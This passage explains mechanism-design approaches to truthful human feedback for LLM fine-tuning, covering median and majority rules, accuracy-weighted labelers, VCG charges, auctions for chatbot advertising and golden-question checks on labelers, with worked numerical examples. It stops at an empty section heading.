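A developer who cannot reliably correct misreports may still be able to choose a rule that gives people no reason to make them. The simplest such rule is to use the median report. Ana, Ben and Chloe want their shared assistant's level of detail to be 2, 6 and 7. When the assistant averaged their reports, they exaggerated until the setting reached 6. The median also gives 6, but they can report honestly, so the developer learns what each of them wants.

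When Ben reports 6 and Chloe reports 7, the median is 6 if Ana reports less than 6, 7 if she reports more than 7, and her own report if it is in between. She can therefore get any setting from 6 to 7, and an honest report of 2 gets her 6, the one she likes best. Chloe faces reports of 2 and 6, so 6 is also the best she can get, and honesty gets it for her. Ben gets exactly what he wants. In every case, the other two reports set a range, and the median is the point in that range closest to the person's own report. Honesty is therefore always a best choice if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it on either side.

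*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) points out that the median is also group-strategyproof, meaning that no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. To bring the setting below 6, Ben or Chloe would have to report less than 6, but a lower setting would leave both of them worse off. To raise it, Ana or Ben would have to report more than 6, and a higher setting would leave both of them worse off.

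The median minimises the sum of the distances to the reports, while the average minimises the sum of the squared distances. Research on strategyproof regression, a forerunner of the work on RLHF, used this difference to fit lines to data from people who each want the line to pass close to their own point. If the fit minimises squared errors, a person can pull the line towards her true point by reporting one further away. If it minimises absolute errors, only the side of the line her reported point is on matters, which in simple cases removes any reason to lie.

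### Several features at once

A median can fail to make honesty the best choice when answers differ in many ways at once, as a chatbot's do. Suppose the developer knows how much each labeler claims to value detail and warmth, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the answer that scores best with those medians.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.4 |
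| Ben | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chloe | 0.2 | 1 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. With the median weights, answer a scores 0.50 and answer b scores 0.45, so the system picks a. Ana prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to her, while a is worth 0.70. If she claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0.1. Answer a then scores 0.35, below b's 0.45, so the system picks b.

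On a single scale, Ana's lie could only move the median away from what she wanted. Here she gives up some warmth, which she likes, to get more detail, which she likes better. The lie works because she has to choose between the two in the available answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such trades by assuming that the system can set each feature independently. If each feature can take any average value from −1 to 1, the possible combinations form a box (a hyperrectangle). The best policy then sets a feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if its weight is negative. Only the sign of the median weight matters, and with an odd number of labelers, most labelers' weights have that sign. Ana likes both detail and warmth, so she has no reason to hide either.

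This assumption also avoids the paper's own 1/k limit on strategyproof methods, because the proof of that limit used answers whose features the system could not combine freely. With a box, each feature becomes a separate vote between two options, where nobody gains by voting against her preference. Many real features can't be combined freely. For example, a chatbot cannot make an answer both as short and as detailed as possible, so a labeler who wants detail may gain by lying about how much she values brevity.

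### Working from uncertain estimates

The developer never sees the weights and has to estimate them from comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from her own comparisons.
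2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that her choices leave plausible.
3. Take one candidate from each labeler's set and find the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of candidates to get all the plausible medians.
4. Choose the policy whose welfare is highest under the plausible median that is worst for it.

Suppose the estimated weights on warmth are 0.5 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben and −0.4 for Chloe, each accurate to within 0.2. The median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Since making answers either warmer or colder might reduce welfare, the system leaves warmth at 0.

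Ben, whose true weight is 0.1, would have liked it at 1. If he had chosen warm answers as consistently as someone with a weight of 0.5, every plausible median would have been positive and he would have got the result he wanted. But he would have gained only 0.1, because warmth matters so little to him. A labeler with stronger feelings would have had less to gain from exaggerating, because her honest choices would already have made the sign of her weight clear.

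Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the most a labeler can gain by lying is of order

κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes. The bound halves if she makes four times as many comparisons. The factor κ is large when her comparisons say little about some way the system might behave, for example because hardly any pair differed in warmth. She can't influence κ, because the developer chooses the pairs. Standard guarantees for this kind of training only require data about the best policy, but here the data must cover every policy, since a liar could push the system towards any of them. If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, honesty would be exactly optimal.

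The bound on lost welfare, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for coverage, is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where k is the number of labelers. The second term comes from errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of labelers. With 100 labelers and 15 features, each labeler would have to make 150,000 comparisons to bring it down to 1. The method may need far less data than its guarantee does, but Kleine Buening and colleagues offer only proofs and no experiments.

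The first term is the gap between the median and the average, and social welfare depends on the average. The proof treats this gap as shrinking when more labelers join, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, most users would rather not read about the aid. The median weight on including it is −1 and the average is 3.2, however many users the developer asks, so the method would leave the information out.

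### Why every strategyproof rule is a menu

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia ask how a system should combine people's preferences, setting aside the problem of estimating them. They describe a system by its impact, which is how much more of each feature it delivers on average than it would if it chose between answers by coin flip.

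For example, suppose a chatbot must choose between a detailed answer and a warm one for half of its questions, and between an answer that is both and one that is neither for the other half. It picks the detailed answer 90 per cent of the time in the first case and the answer with both qualities 70 per cent of the time in the second. Its impact on detail is ½(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3, and its impact on warmth is ½(−0.4 + 0.2) = −0.1. A user who values detail at 1 and warmth at 2 is better off by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per question than if the chatbot had chosen by coin flip.

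In this framework, a model's effect on everyone's welfare depends only on these few numbers, however many parameters it has. The impacts that models can achieve form the impact space, a convex shape with flat sides, though not necessarily a box. Each person's ideal system is normally at one of its corners, where the system always gives the answer she prefers. The developer must choose a point in this shape. The framework assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the developer knows which questions people will ask.

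Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to apply an older result, that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it works like a menu for each person. The other people's reports determine which impacts are on her menu, and the rule gives her the one she likes best. No lie can then get her anything better. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, everything a person could bring about by changing her report forms a menu. Her own preferences don't affect what is on it, and honesty must give her the best item, or she would have a reason to lie.

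Under the median, Ana had a menu of settings from 6 to 7 and got the one closest to her ideal. Under averaging, if the others honestly report 6 and 7, her menu runs from 4.3 to 7.7. The setting closest to her ideal of 2 is now 4.3, but an honest report gets her 5, so she has to lie to get 4.3.

The result makes it easier to check a proposed rule, but it doesn't give the developer a list of good ones. Even for simple lotteries over a few outcomes, nobody has an explicit description of every strategyproof rule. Some researchers let a computer search for rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes auctions in which a neural network learns the rule, and training penalises it based on the most that any bidder could gain by lying. But the training program has to find the best lie itself. If it misses a profitable lie, the rule will look strategyproof during training and fail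 against a bidder who finds that lie.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a large family of rules that make honesty the best choice. For each question, these rules use which of two answers each person would choose, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to give it. The rules ignore how strongly people feel, so exaggerating achieves nothing. A person who votes for the answer she likes less may get a worse result on that question and can't get a better one, and her vote doesn't affect any other question.

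Majority voting on each question is one such rule. Another is random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and does what she wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model giving varied answers can match the rule's average effect on everyone, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer does not need a separate model for each person.

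The proof for majority voting covers only questions with two possible answers. With three or more, a voter whose favourite cannot win may again do better by voting for another answer. This restriction is serious because real chatbots choose from a vast number of possible answers. Random dictatorship remains strategyproof with any number of answers, because a person's report affects the result only when the system has picked her.

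The loss from random dictatorship varied across the four domains in which the researchers had modelled people's preferences. The table shows this loss as a share of the best possible improvement over coin flips.

| Domain | Average share who prefer the more popular answer | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Accuracy of fitted preferences on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
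| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 70.5% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more, because the system more often follows someone in the minority. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the fitted preferences predicted people's other choices only slightly better than chance, and errors in fitting can look like disagreement between people. The food data came from only 19 participants.

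Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed probabilities, there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible improvement. This happens when a small group cares a great deal about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. For example, always including the Pell Grant information would raise average welfare by 1.6 units compared with a coin flip. Random dictatorship includes it only 20 per cent of the time, which lowers welfare by 0.96, and majority voting never includes it, which lowers welfare by 1.6.

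A developer could protect the low-income students with a welfare floor, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse. The system would give extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below a set level of welfare. But, like MaxMin-RLHF, a floor gives people a reason to look worse off than they are.

### Giving accurate labelers more weight

A different approach rewards labelers with future influence. Hao and Duan proposed it in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) and developed it further in their 2026 paper. They consider platforms that can eventually check the truth. A navigation app, for example, might ask drivers whether a road is congested and later get the answer from sensors in the road. In each round, workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct. The platform trains its model on a weighted average of their reports. Once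 it knows the truth, it updates each worker's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × her average squared error)

where α is a small number that sets how quickly weights fall.

Hao and Duan assume that a worker wants the largest possible total weight over time, because weight brings influence or pay. Honesty is then her best choice. If she believes that the chance of congestion is p and reports q, her expected squared error is

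(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. A driver who thinks congestion is 70 per cent likely expects an error of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

The wrong formula can reward misreporting. Suppose the platform gave a weight of 1 for reports within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for reports within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A worker who believed the chance was 60 per cent would expect a weight of 0.3 if she was honest and 0.6 if she reported 80 per cent. Hao and Duan show that some standard methods have similar flaws. One estimates the truth from the reports, so workers gain by agreeing with the majority. Another, called Hedge, shrinks weights exponentially as errors grow, which penalises large errors too lightly and encourages workers to overstate their confidence.

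With N workers and T rounds, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five workers over 500 rounds, this bound averages 0.12 per round, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1. With weekly model updates, 500 rounds would take nearly ten years. Hao and Duan also prove that the excess grows in proportion to √T if the platform can ask only one worker per round. If the platform's check of the truth is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a worker's best report is still within 5 percentage points of her true belief.

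In a simulation, the most accurate of five workers had more than 90 per cent of the total weight after 500 rounds. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy. Over 20 rounds, their rule did better than every method they compared it with, and the median came second. They counted how often the trained model was right when the original was wrong, but did not subtract cases where training had made a correct answer wrong. The reports came from radio measurements, so the experiment did not test whether real people would be honest.

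Unlike the labelers in the rest of this section, these workers have no stake in what the model learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that real labelers are likely to care about how the final system behaves. A driver who wants less traffic on her own street could report honestly about other streets to build up weight, then falsely claim that hers is congested. In a setup with five workers, 500 rounds and 20 questions per round, one completely false answer would reduce her weight by less than 0.3 per cent. The rule also cannot settle disagreements about what people want, because no sensor can measure how warm a chatbot's answer ought to be.

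### Pacts and fake accounts

All these guarantees concern one person with one account. They don't necessarily hold when people coordinate or when someone registers several times.

| Rule | When honesty is best | Welfare | Information needed | Can a pact help its members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median on one scale | Preferences are single-peaked | Ignores strength of feeling | One report per person | No |
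| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Approximately, if features vary independently | Close to the best if opinions are symmetric and data plentiful | Many varied comparisons per labeler | Yes |
| Majority vote on each question | Each question has two answers | Ignores strength of feeling | Each person's choice on each question | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Always | 16 to 42% lost in four domains, with no limit in the worst case | What each person would choose | Yes |
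| Weighting by accuracy | Workers care only about expected total weight | Approaches the accuracy of the best worker | The truth, after a delay, over many rounds | Not to gain weight |

Majority voting lets people trade votes. Suppose Ana wants the chatbot to list its sources, Ben wants it to use metric units, and Chloe opposes both requests. Ana and Ben also oppose each other's requests, so each request fails by two votes to one. Ana and Ben would each gain 3 if their own request passed and lose 1 if the other's did. If each votes for the other's request, both requests pass and Ana and Ben each gain 2. If Chloe loses 1 on each request, total welfare rises by 2, because the trade has let Ana and Ben express how much they care. If she loses 3 on each, total welfare falls by 2. The same trade works under Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which in effect decides each feature by majority vote.

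Pacts can also fix the main weakness of random dictatorship. When 100 labelers had different favourites but shared a second choice worth 0.99 to each, the rule almost never picked that second choice. If they all agreed to name it, each would get 0.99 instead of about 0.01. Any one of them could still gain very slightly by breaking the agreement, so they would have to trust each other.

Fake accounts are a greater danger, because one person can create them without anyone's cooperation. If Ana registers twice more and reports her true preference of 2 each time, the five reports are 2, 2, 2, 6 and 7, and the median falls from 6 to 2. With majority voting, the number of accounts she needs depends on how closely people are divided. Among 1,000 voters, she needs 21 fake accounts to overturn a split of 510 to 490, but 661 to overturn one of 830 to 170. Random dictatorship has no such threshold,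 and every extra account increases her influence on every question.

Weighting by accuracy gradually removes the influence of fake accounts that give bad answers, but it also gives people a reason to abandon an account and register again. Weights in Hao and Duan's rule never rise. In the setup with five workers and 500 rounds, a good worker with an average squared error of 0.05 would finish with a weight of about 0.26. If new accounts started at 1, like the original ones, anyone who registered again would have almost four times that worker's influence. Hao and Duan's analysis of newcomers assumes that they start with less weight than established workers. That removes the reason to register again but slows down honest newcomers. One who starts with a tenth of an established worker's weight, and whose average squared error is lower by 0.1, could need about 430 rounds to catch up.

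## Can charging people for their influence make them truthful?

In the Pell Grant example, a student who would gain 20 units from reading about the grant has one vote, the same as a well-off user who would lose 1 unit. If people had to pay for their influence, a developer could take into account how strongly they feel, because anyone who exaggerated would risk paying more than the result was worth to them.

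The standard way to set the price is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. Each party reports how much money every possible outcome is worth to it. The developer picks the outcome with the highest reported total and charges each party the loss it causes the others.

Suppose three groups will share a chatbot, and the developer has two candidate models, A and B.

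| | Value of A | Value of B | Most the others could have without this group | What the others get from B | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | | | 5 |

If everyone is honest, B wins by 9 to 8. Without group 2, A would have won and the other two groups would have had 8 between them instead of 4, so group 2 pays 4. By the same reasoning, group 3 pays 1. Group 1 did not change the outcome, so it pays nothing.

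Group 1 can get A by claiming that A is worth 8 to it, which raises A's total to 10. The other groups then get a total value of 2 instead of 9, so group 1 pays 7 for a model that is worth 6 to it. Group 2 can't get B more cheaply by understating its value. It pays 4 for B if it claims any value above 4, and if it claims less, A wins.

A group's report can change which outcome the developer picks, but not the price of any outcome. Second-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, make people honest for the same reason. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a bidder values an item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. She pays 7 whether she bids 10 or 12, and loses the item if she bids 5.

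In a large group, most people may pay nothing. Suppose 100 people use the chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant. The information is worth $20 to each of 20 low-income students, or $400 in total, and it costs the other 80 users a total of $80. Without any one of the students, the benefit would still be $380, which exceeds the $80 cost. The chatbot therefore includes the information, and nobody pays because no single person changes the decision.

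### Charging groups for fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible answer. In one version, scores run from 0 to 1 and each group's favourite answer scores 1. The company multiplies each group's average score for the model's answers by the group's size, adds the results and subtracts a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. It trains the model to maximise this total, as developers commonly do when they combine several people's preferences.

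Without charges, groups have a reason to exaggerate their dislikes. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can always gain by lying if it prefers some answers to others but scores them all above zero. In the version with a top score of 1, it only has to lower the score it reports for its least favourite answer. If its lowest score is already zero, other lies work under conditions that they consider very likely.

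For example, suppose two groups have one member each, and the starting model gives a careful answer half the time and a joke the other half. Group 1 scores the careful answer 1 and the joke 0.5, and group 2 does the reverse. The table uses the KL divergence, a standard penalty, with a weight of 1.

| Group 1's score for the joke | Share of careful answers | True value to group 1 | Charge | Value minus charge |
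|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 0 (false) | 62% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The charge is the VCG charge, except that it counts the penalty as a loss to another party. A group can do no better than report its preferences and size honestly, whatever the other groups report. An honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. But the formula works only if the training objective adds up the groups' values, so it cannot remove the incentive to misreport under MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the worst-off labeler.

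For common penalties such as the KL divergence, this charge is essentially the only one that makes groups report truthfully. Any other truthful payment rule differs from it by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The company can add a flat fee or discount, but it can't change how steeply the charge rises when a group exaggerates. It also can't rely on adding a fee, because in some cases almost any fee would leave an honest group with a loss.

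The company might therefore fail to cover its training costs. If all three groups in the first example preferred B, none of them would change the outcome, so none would pay. The company also can't simply share out the money it does collect, because a group could then gain by misreporting. If the company refunded the 5 in equal parts, Group 1 could claim that A was worth 6.9. B would stay just ahead, but the other groups' charges would rise to 6.8 in total, which would raise Group 1's refund from 1.67 to 2.27.

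Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation. The company has to know which model it would have trained without each group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can avoid extra training by using the best substitute among the versions it saved during the main run. But those versions depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Alternatively, the company can train a model without the group and stop early. This preserves the incentive to be honest, but the company may end up owing the group money.

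Small errors in the reward models create only a limited incentive to lie. If the company's estimate of a group's scores is off by at most ε for any answer, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. For 100 people and errors of up to 0.05, the maximum gain is 10, compared with the 100 that a perfect model would be worth to them.

The researchers tested the charge with Llama-2 7B, a small language model, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. With charges, honesty did best in every case. The researchers picked the best model from a fixed set of blends, and VCG guarantees that honesty does best in that setting, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

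### When people cannot put a price on an answer

Few labelers could say how many dollars a chatbot's tone is worth to them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead ask them to divide 100 per cent between the possible answers in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Labelers can manipulate these percentages too. Suppose one labeler gives the first of two answers 60 per cent and everyone else gives it 20 per cent. A rule that takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales these figures to total 100 per cent gives the first answer a third. If the labeler claims 13/15 (about 87 per cent) instead, the first answer gets exactly the 60 per cent she wanted, however many other labelers there are.

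Park and colleagues charge each labeler for moving the result away from the others' opinions, which makes honesty a best choice whatever the others report. A similar charge would make honesty a best choice for Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose assistant averages the levels of detail they report. Their ideal levels are 2, 6 and 7. Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance between the setting and their ideal. If Chloe is honest, she moves the setting from 4, the average without her, to 5. This raises the other two's combined loss from 8 to 10, so she pays 2, and her own loss of 4 brings her total to 6. If she reports 10 instead, the setting rises to 6. Her own loss falls to 1, but she pays 8, for a total of 9.

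This charge assumes that the same formula gives everyone's loss in money. If Chloe cares four times as much as the formula implies, her total is 18 when she is honest and 12 when she reports 10, so she will exaggerate. Her exaggeration moves the setting to 6, which minimises the three people's true total loss. But a developer who takes her report at face value will think she wants 10.

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate money values from comparisons. In their case study, a grid operator pays households to change when they use electricity. It asks each household to choose between pairs of options, estimates the household's costs from the answers, and uses those estimates to calculate VCG payments. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number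 of questions.

Households never have to name a sum, but the operator still needs to convert their choices into money. It judges how strongly a household feels by how consistently it chooses, and Landolt and colleagues assume the operator already knows how consistency relates to cost. If one household simply chooses more carelessly than another, the operator will underestimate how much the careless household minds.

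It is also unclear who would charge labelers, since developers normally pay them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could adjust each labeler's payment. A company could pay everyone a flat fee minus the charge, which would leave the incentive intact. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications and prefer rules that don't need them. Charges for influence also don't motivate labelers who don't care how the model turns out. Those labelers need a wage that rewards honest work. Park and colleagues' experiments trained models on ratings of summaries but did not test the charges.

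### Auctions for influence over a chatbot's answers

Advertisers are more used to paying for influence. According to *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026), the generalised second-price auction has dominated search advertising. In that auction, each advertiser pays a price set by the next-highest bid, but bidding honestly isn't always the advertiser's best strategy. Advertising in chatbots is harder to sell because several advertisers may want to influence the same answer.

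*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction for an advert that is generated one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a single number as its bid. The auctioneer mixes the models' probabilities for the next token in proportion to the bids. With two fictitious advertisers, an airline and a resort, this can produce a joint advert that invites people to fly with one and stay at the other.

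An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the token, and then it pays the lowest bid that would have changed it. Suppose an airline bids 1, a resort bids 2, and each advertiser's model would always put that advertiser's name next. The resort's name then appears two-thirds of the time. If the resort needed to bid at least 1.5 to get its name in on a given draw, it pays 1.5.

Under this rule, a higher bid always moves the text closer to what the advertiser's model would write, and the advertiser pays more only when it gets a better result. The guarantee assumes that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's true model. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an advertiser could gain by falsifying its model.

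Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, disagree, and a simple example supports them. Suppose an advertiser's model would use a certain word 60 per cent of the time, and a rival that bids 1 would use it 20 per cent of the time. With its true model, the advertiser must bid 9 to raise the word's frequency to 56 per cent, and pays about 0.56 on average. If it instead submits a false model that always uses the word, it can bid 1, get 60 per cent and pay about 0.15. Soumalias and colleagues add that an advertiser could pay for a whole sentence about cheap flights and then lose the auction for the name at the end.

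In the MOSAIC auction, advertisers report how much they value each complete reply, or submit a language model from which the platform calculates that value. The platform generates some candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring those that advertisers value and that an ordinary chatbot would be likely to give. An advertiser can't do better by misreporting, whatever the other advertisers report.

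For example, suppose a mention is worth 2 to a music school, and the chance of one is 20 per cent if the school does not bid. With a standard weight of 1 on staying close to ordinary replies, an honest bid raises the chance to 65 per cent. The school then pays 0.47 on average, which leaves it with an average gain of 0.82, compared with 0.40 if it does not bid. If it claims a mention is worth 4, the chance rises to 93 per cent, but it pays 1.27 on average and gains only 0.60.

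Soumalias and colleagues avoid ordinary VCG because it requires the platform to find the best possible outcome, which is impractical with language models. Settling for a merely good outcome can reward lying. Suppose the developer in the first example trains A, and trains B only if A's total is below 8. If group 3 is honest, A scores 8 and wins, which is worth 2 to the group. If group 3 claims that A is worth only 1, the developer also trains B and chooses it. The group then gets a model worth 4 and pays 1, for a net gain of 3. MOSAIC avoids this problem because its payments depend only on the replies the platform has generated, so honesty is best even if there are very few replies.

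In tests with 50 queries and two invented advertisers for each, about 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the estimated ideal. An honest advertiser can still end up with a loss, because a reply may harm it whether or not it takes part.

Other designs differ mainly in when the auction takes place. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), advertisers bid for prominence before the language model writes a summary that reflects the result. Auctions that compare finished replies can take more account of context, but according to *LLM-Auction* (2025), they need more computation as the number of advertisers or candidates grows.

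*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another auction that sells influence token by token, this time with a guarantee of honesty. Advertisers report what each possible next token would be worth to them, given how the reply might continue. Each report has to be consistent with the advertiser's earlier ones, so an advertiser can't wait for a favourable sentence and then change its reports. In simulations with three advertisers per topic, the auction scored 0.52 on a measure of welfare, compared with 0.44 for MOSAIC and 0.51 for a second-price auction over finished replies.

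Few advertisers could calculate such reports, so Liu and colleagues propose that the platform do it for them, using a model trained on advertising data. Advertisers would then have to trust a platform that earns more when it overestimates what they are willing to pay.

The user doesn't bid in any of these auctions. In MOSAIC and in the auction by Liu and colleagues, her interests count only through a penalty for departing from an ordinary reply, whose size the platform sets. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) gives her somewhat more protection by counting unpaid content in the total and admitting an advert only if it increases that total.

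### Tight budgets, pacts and fake groups

VCG adds up what people would pay, so it treats people who can't pay much as if they didn't care much. Suppose the 80 well-off users would each pay $1 to avoid reading about the Pell Grant, and the 20 students could each afford only $3 to have it included. The chatbot would leave the information out, because $80 is more than $60, however much the students needed it.

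A tight budget can also give a group a reason to misreport. Group 2 paid 4 for a model that was worth 5 to it. If it is so short of money that each unit it pays matters twice as much, the charge is equivalent to a loss of 8, which is more than the model is worth to it. It would do better to claim less than 4, let A win and pay nothing.

Differences in wealth are less of a problem among hospitals or company departments with similar budgets than among private users. Sun and colleagues' limit on scores also stops a rich group from claiming more per member than a poor one. But the charge is in money, so the guarantee holds only if a point of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group. A flat grant could help poorer groups pay without changing what they gain by lying, but somebody would have to fund it.

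Pacts between groups are harder to prevent. Groups 2 and 3 both prefer model B and pay a total of 5 when they report honestly. If each claims that B is worth 10, B would still win if either group's report were removed, so neither pays anything. Neither group gains by breaking the pact, because a group that switched to reporting honestly would still get B and pay nothing.

A single group can do the same by registering twice. If group 1 sets up two accounts and each claims that A is worth 20, A wins by 42 to 9. A would still win if either one of the accounts were removed, so group 1 pays nothing for its favourite model, even though B is worth more in total. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers a group that exaggerates its size, but not one that pretends to be two groups.

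A company that trains a model for five hospitals can check that each one exists and count its staff, which limits what fake groups could claim. A platform that takes feedback from anonymous accounts can't make these checks, so anyone who opens a second account could gain influence without paying for it.

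## How can a developer pay for honest feedback it cannot check?

A hired labeler may care only about her pay and the effort the work takes, not about how the model turns out. Suppose Ana gets 10 cents for each pair of chatbot answers she compares. She would give up 4 cents to avoid the effort of reading both answers, and clicking at random takes no effort. Reading therefore leaves her with a net gain of 6 cents, compared with 10 cents for clicking at random, so flat pay gives her no reason to read.

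Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeler as someone who judges a share of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Under flat pay with no monitoring, she does best by flipping a coin for all of them. They cite evidence that the noise rate exceeds 20 per cent in many preference datasets.

A question about taste has no correct answer, so the developer cannot check Ana's choices against one. It might instead pay her 10 cents whenever her choice matches that of another labeler, Ben. Suppose each question offers a brief answer and a detailed one. Ana and Ben both prefer the brief answer on 60 per cent of questions and the detailed one on 10 per cent. On another 15 per cent only Ana prefers the detailed answer, and on the remaining 15 per cent only Ben does.

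When Ana prefers the detailed answer, which happens a quarter of the time, Ben agrees only 40 per cent of the time. She can expect to earn 4 cents if she reports her real preference and 6 cents if she claims to prefer the brief answer. If both labelers reason this way, every label will favour brief answers, and the developer will never learn that each labeler sometimes wants more detail.

### Questions with known answers

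A developer can mix in check questions, also called golden questions, whose answers it already knows. Suppose Ana gets 95 per cent of these right if she reads and half if she guesses. If the developer pays a bonus for getting at least 8 out of 10 right, she will earn it 99 per cent of the time by reading and 5 per cent of the time by guessing. If reading the whole batch costs her $4 worth of effort, a bonus of about $4.30 makes reading worthwhile.

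This works only if Ana can't tell which questions are the checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds of check on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person answered nine questions by picking the safer of two chatbot answers, and two of the questions were checks. Anyone who got both checks right received a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks contained an instruction such as "select Response 2", while the other 45 saw the same questions without the instruction.

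| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions if the labeler passed | Accuracy if she failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The checks that looked ordinary were better at separating careful labelers from careless ones, although the groups were small. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment does not show whether the bonus made people more careful.

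Liu, Cai and colleagues chose pairs for checking labelers by selecting those on which a reward model's predictions were most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, people's choices matched the model's on more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of pairs. But people rarely disagree on these pairs, so a labeler who reads everything and then reports what she thinks most people prefer would pass every check.

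The developer could have an expert recheck ordinary labels instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 labels to judge one labeler reliably, because many of the choices were close calls. For a labeler who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the company might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

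One proposal is to ask the labeler some questions twice. Suppose she repeats her answer 95 per cent of the time when she reads the question and half of the time when she guesses. If she reads only half of the questions, she will repeat her answer about 73 per cent of the time. This method doesn't penalise unusual tastes, because it compares each person only with herself. But a labeler who always picks the longer answer will repeat every answer without reading anything.

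Honest people can also give inconsistent answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and form preferences on the spot from cues in the question. A bonus for consistency could encourage such people to memorise opinions they made up when first asked.

### How much does more checking help?

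A pass mark encourages a labeler to do just enough to pass. With more checks, a careful labeler becomes more certain of getting the bonus, so she can guess a little more often and still expect to get it. The company can raise the pass mark in response, but then she sometimes misses it by bad luck. Since most people dislike risk, the company has to pay her more to make up for this.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than if it could see how carefully each labeler works. With a pass mark, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay rises steadily with the number of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no contract can improve on that rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by a little more than half with a pass mark and by three-quarters with proportional pay.

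Bonuses may still be useful in practice. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a pass mark lets the company determine how much care a labeler takes, while proportional pay gives it less control.

### Paying for accurate confidence

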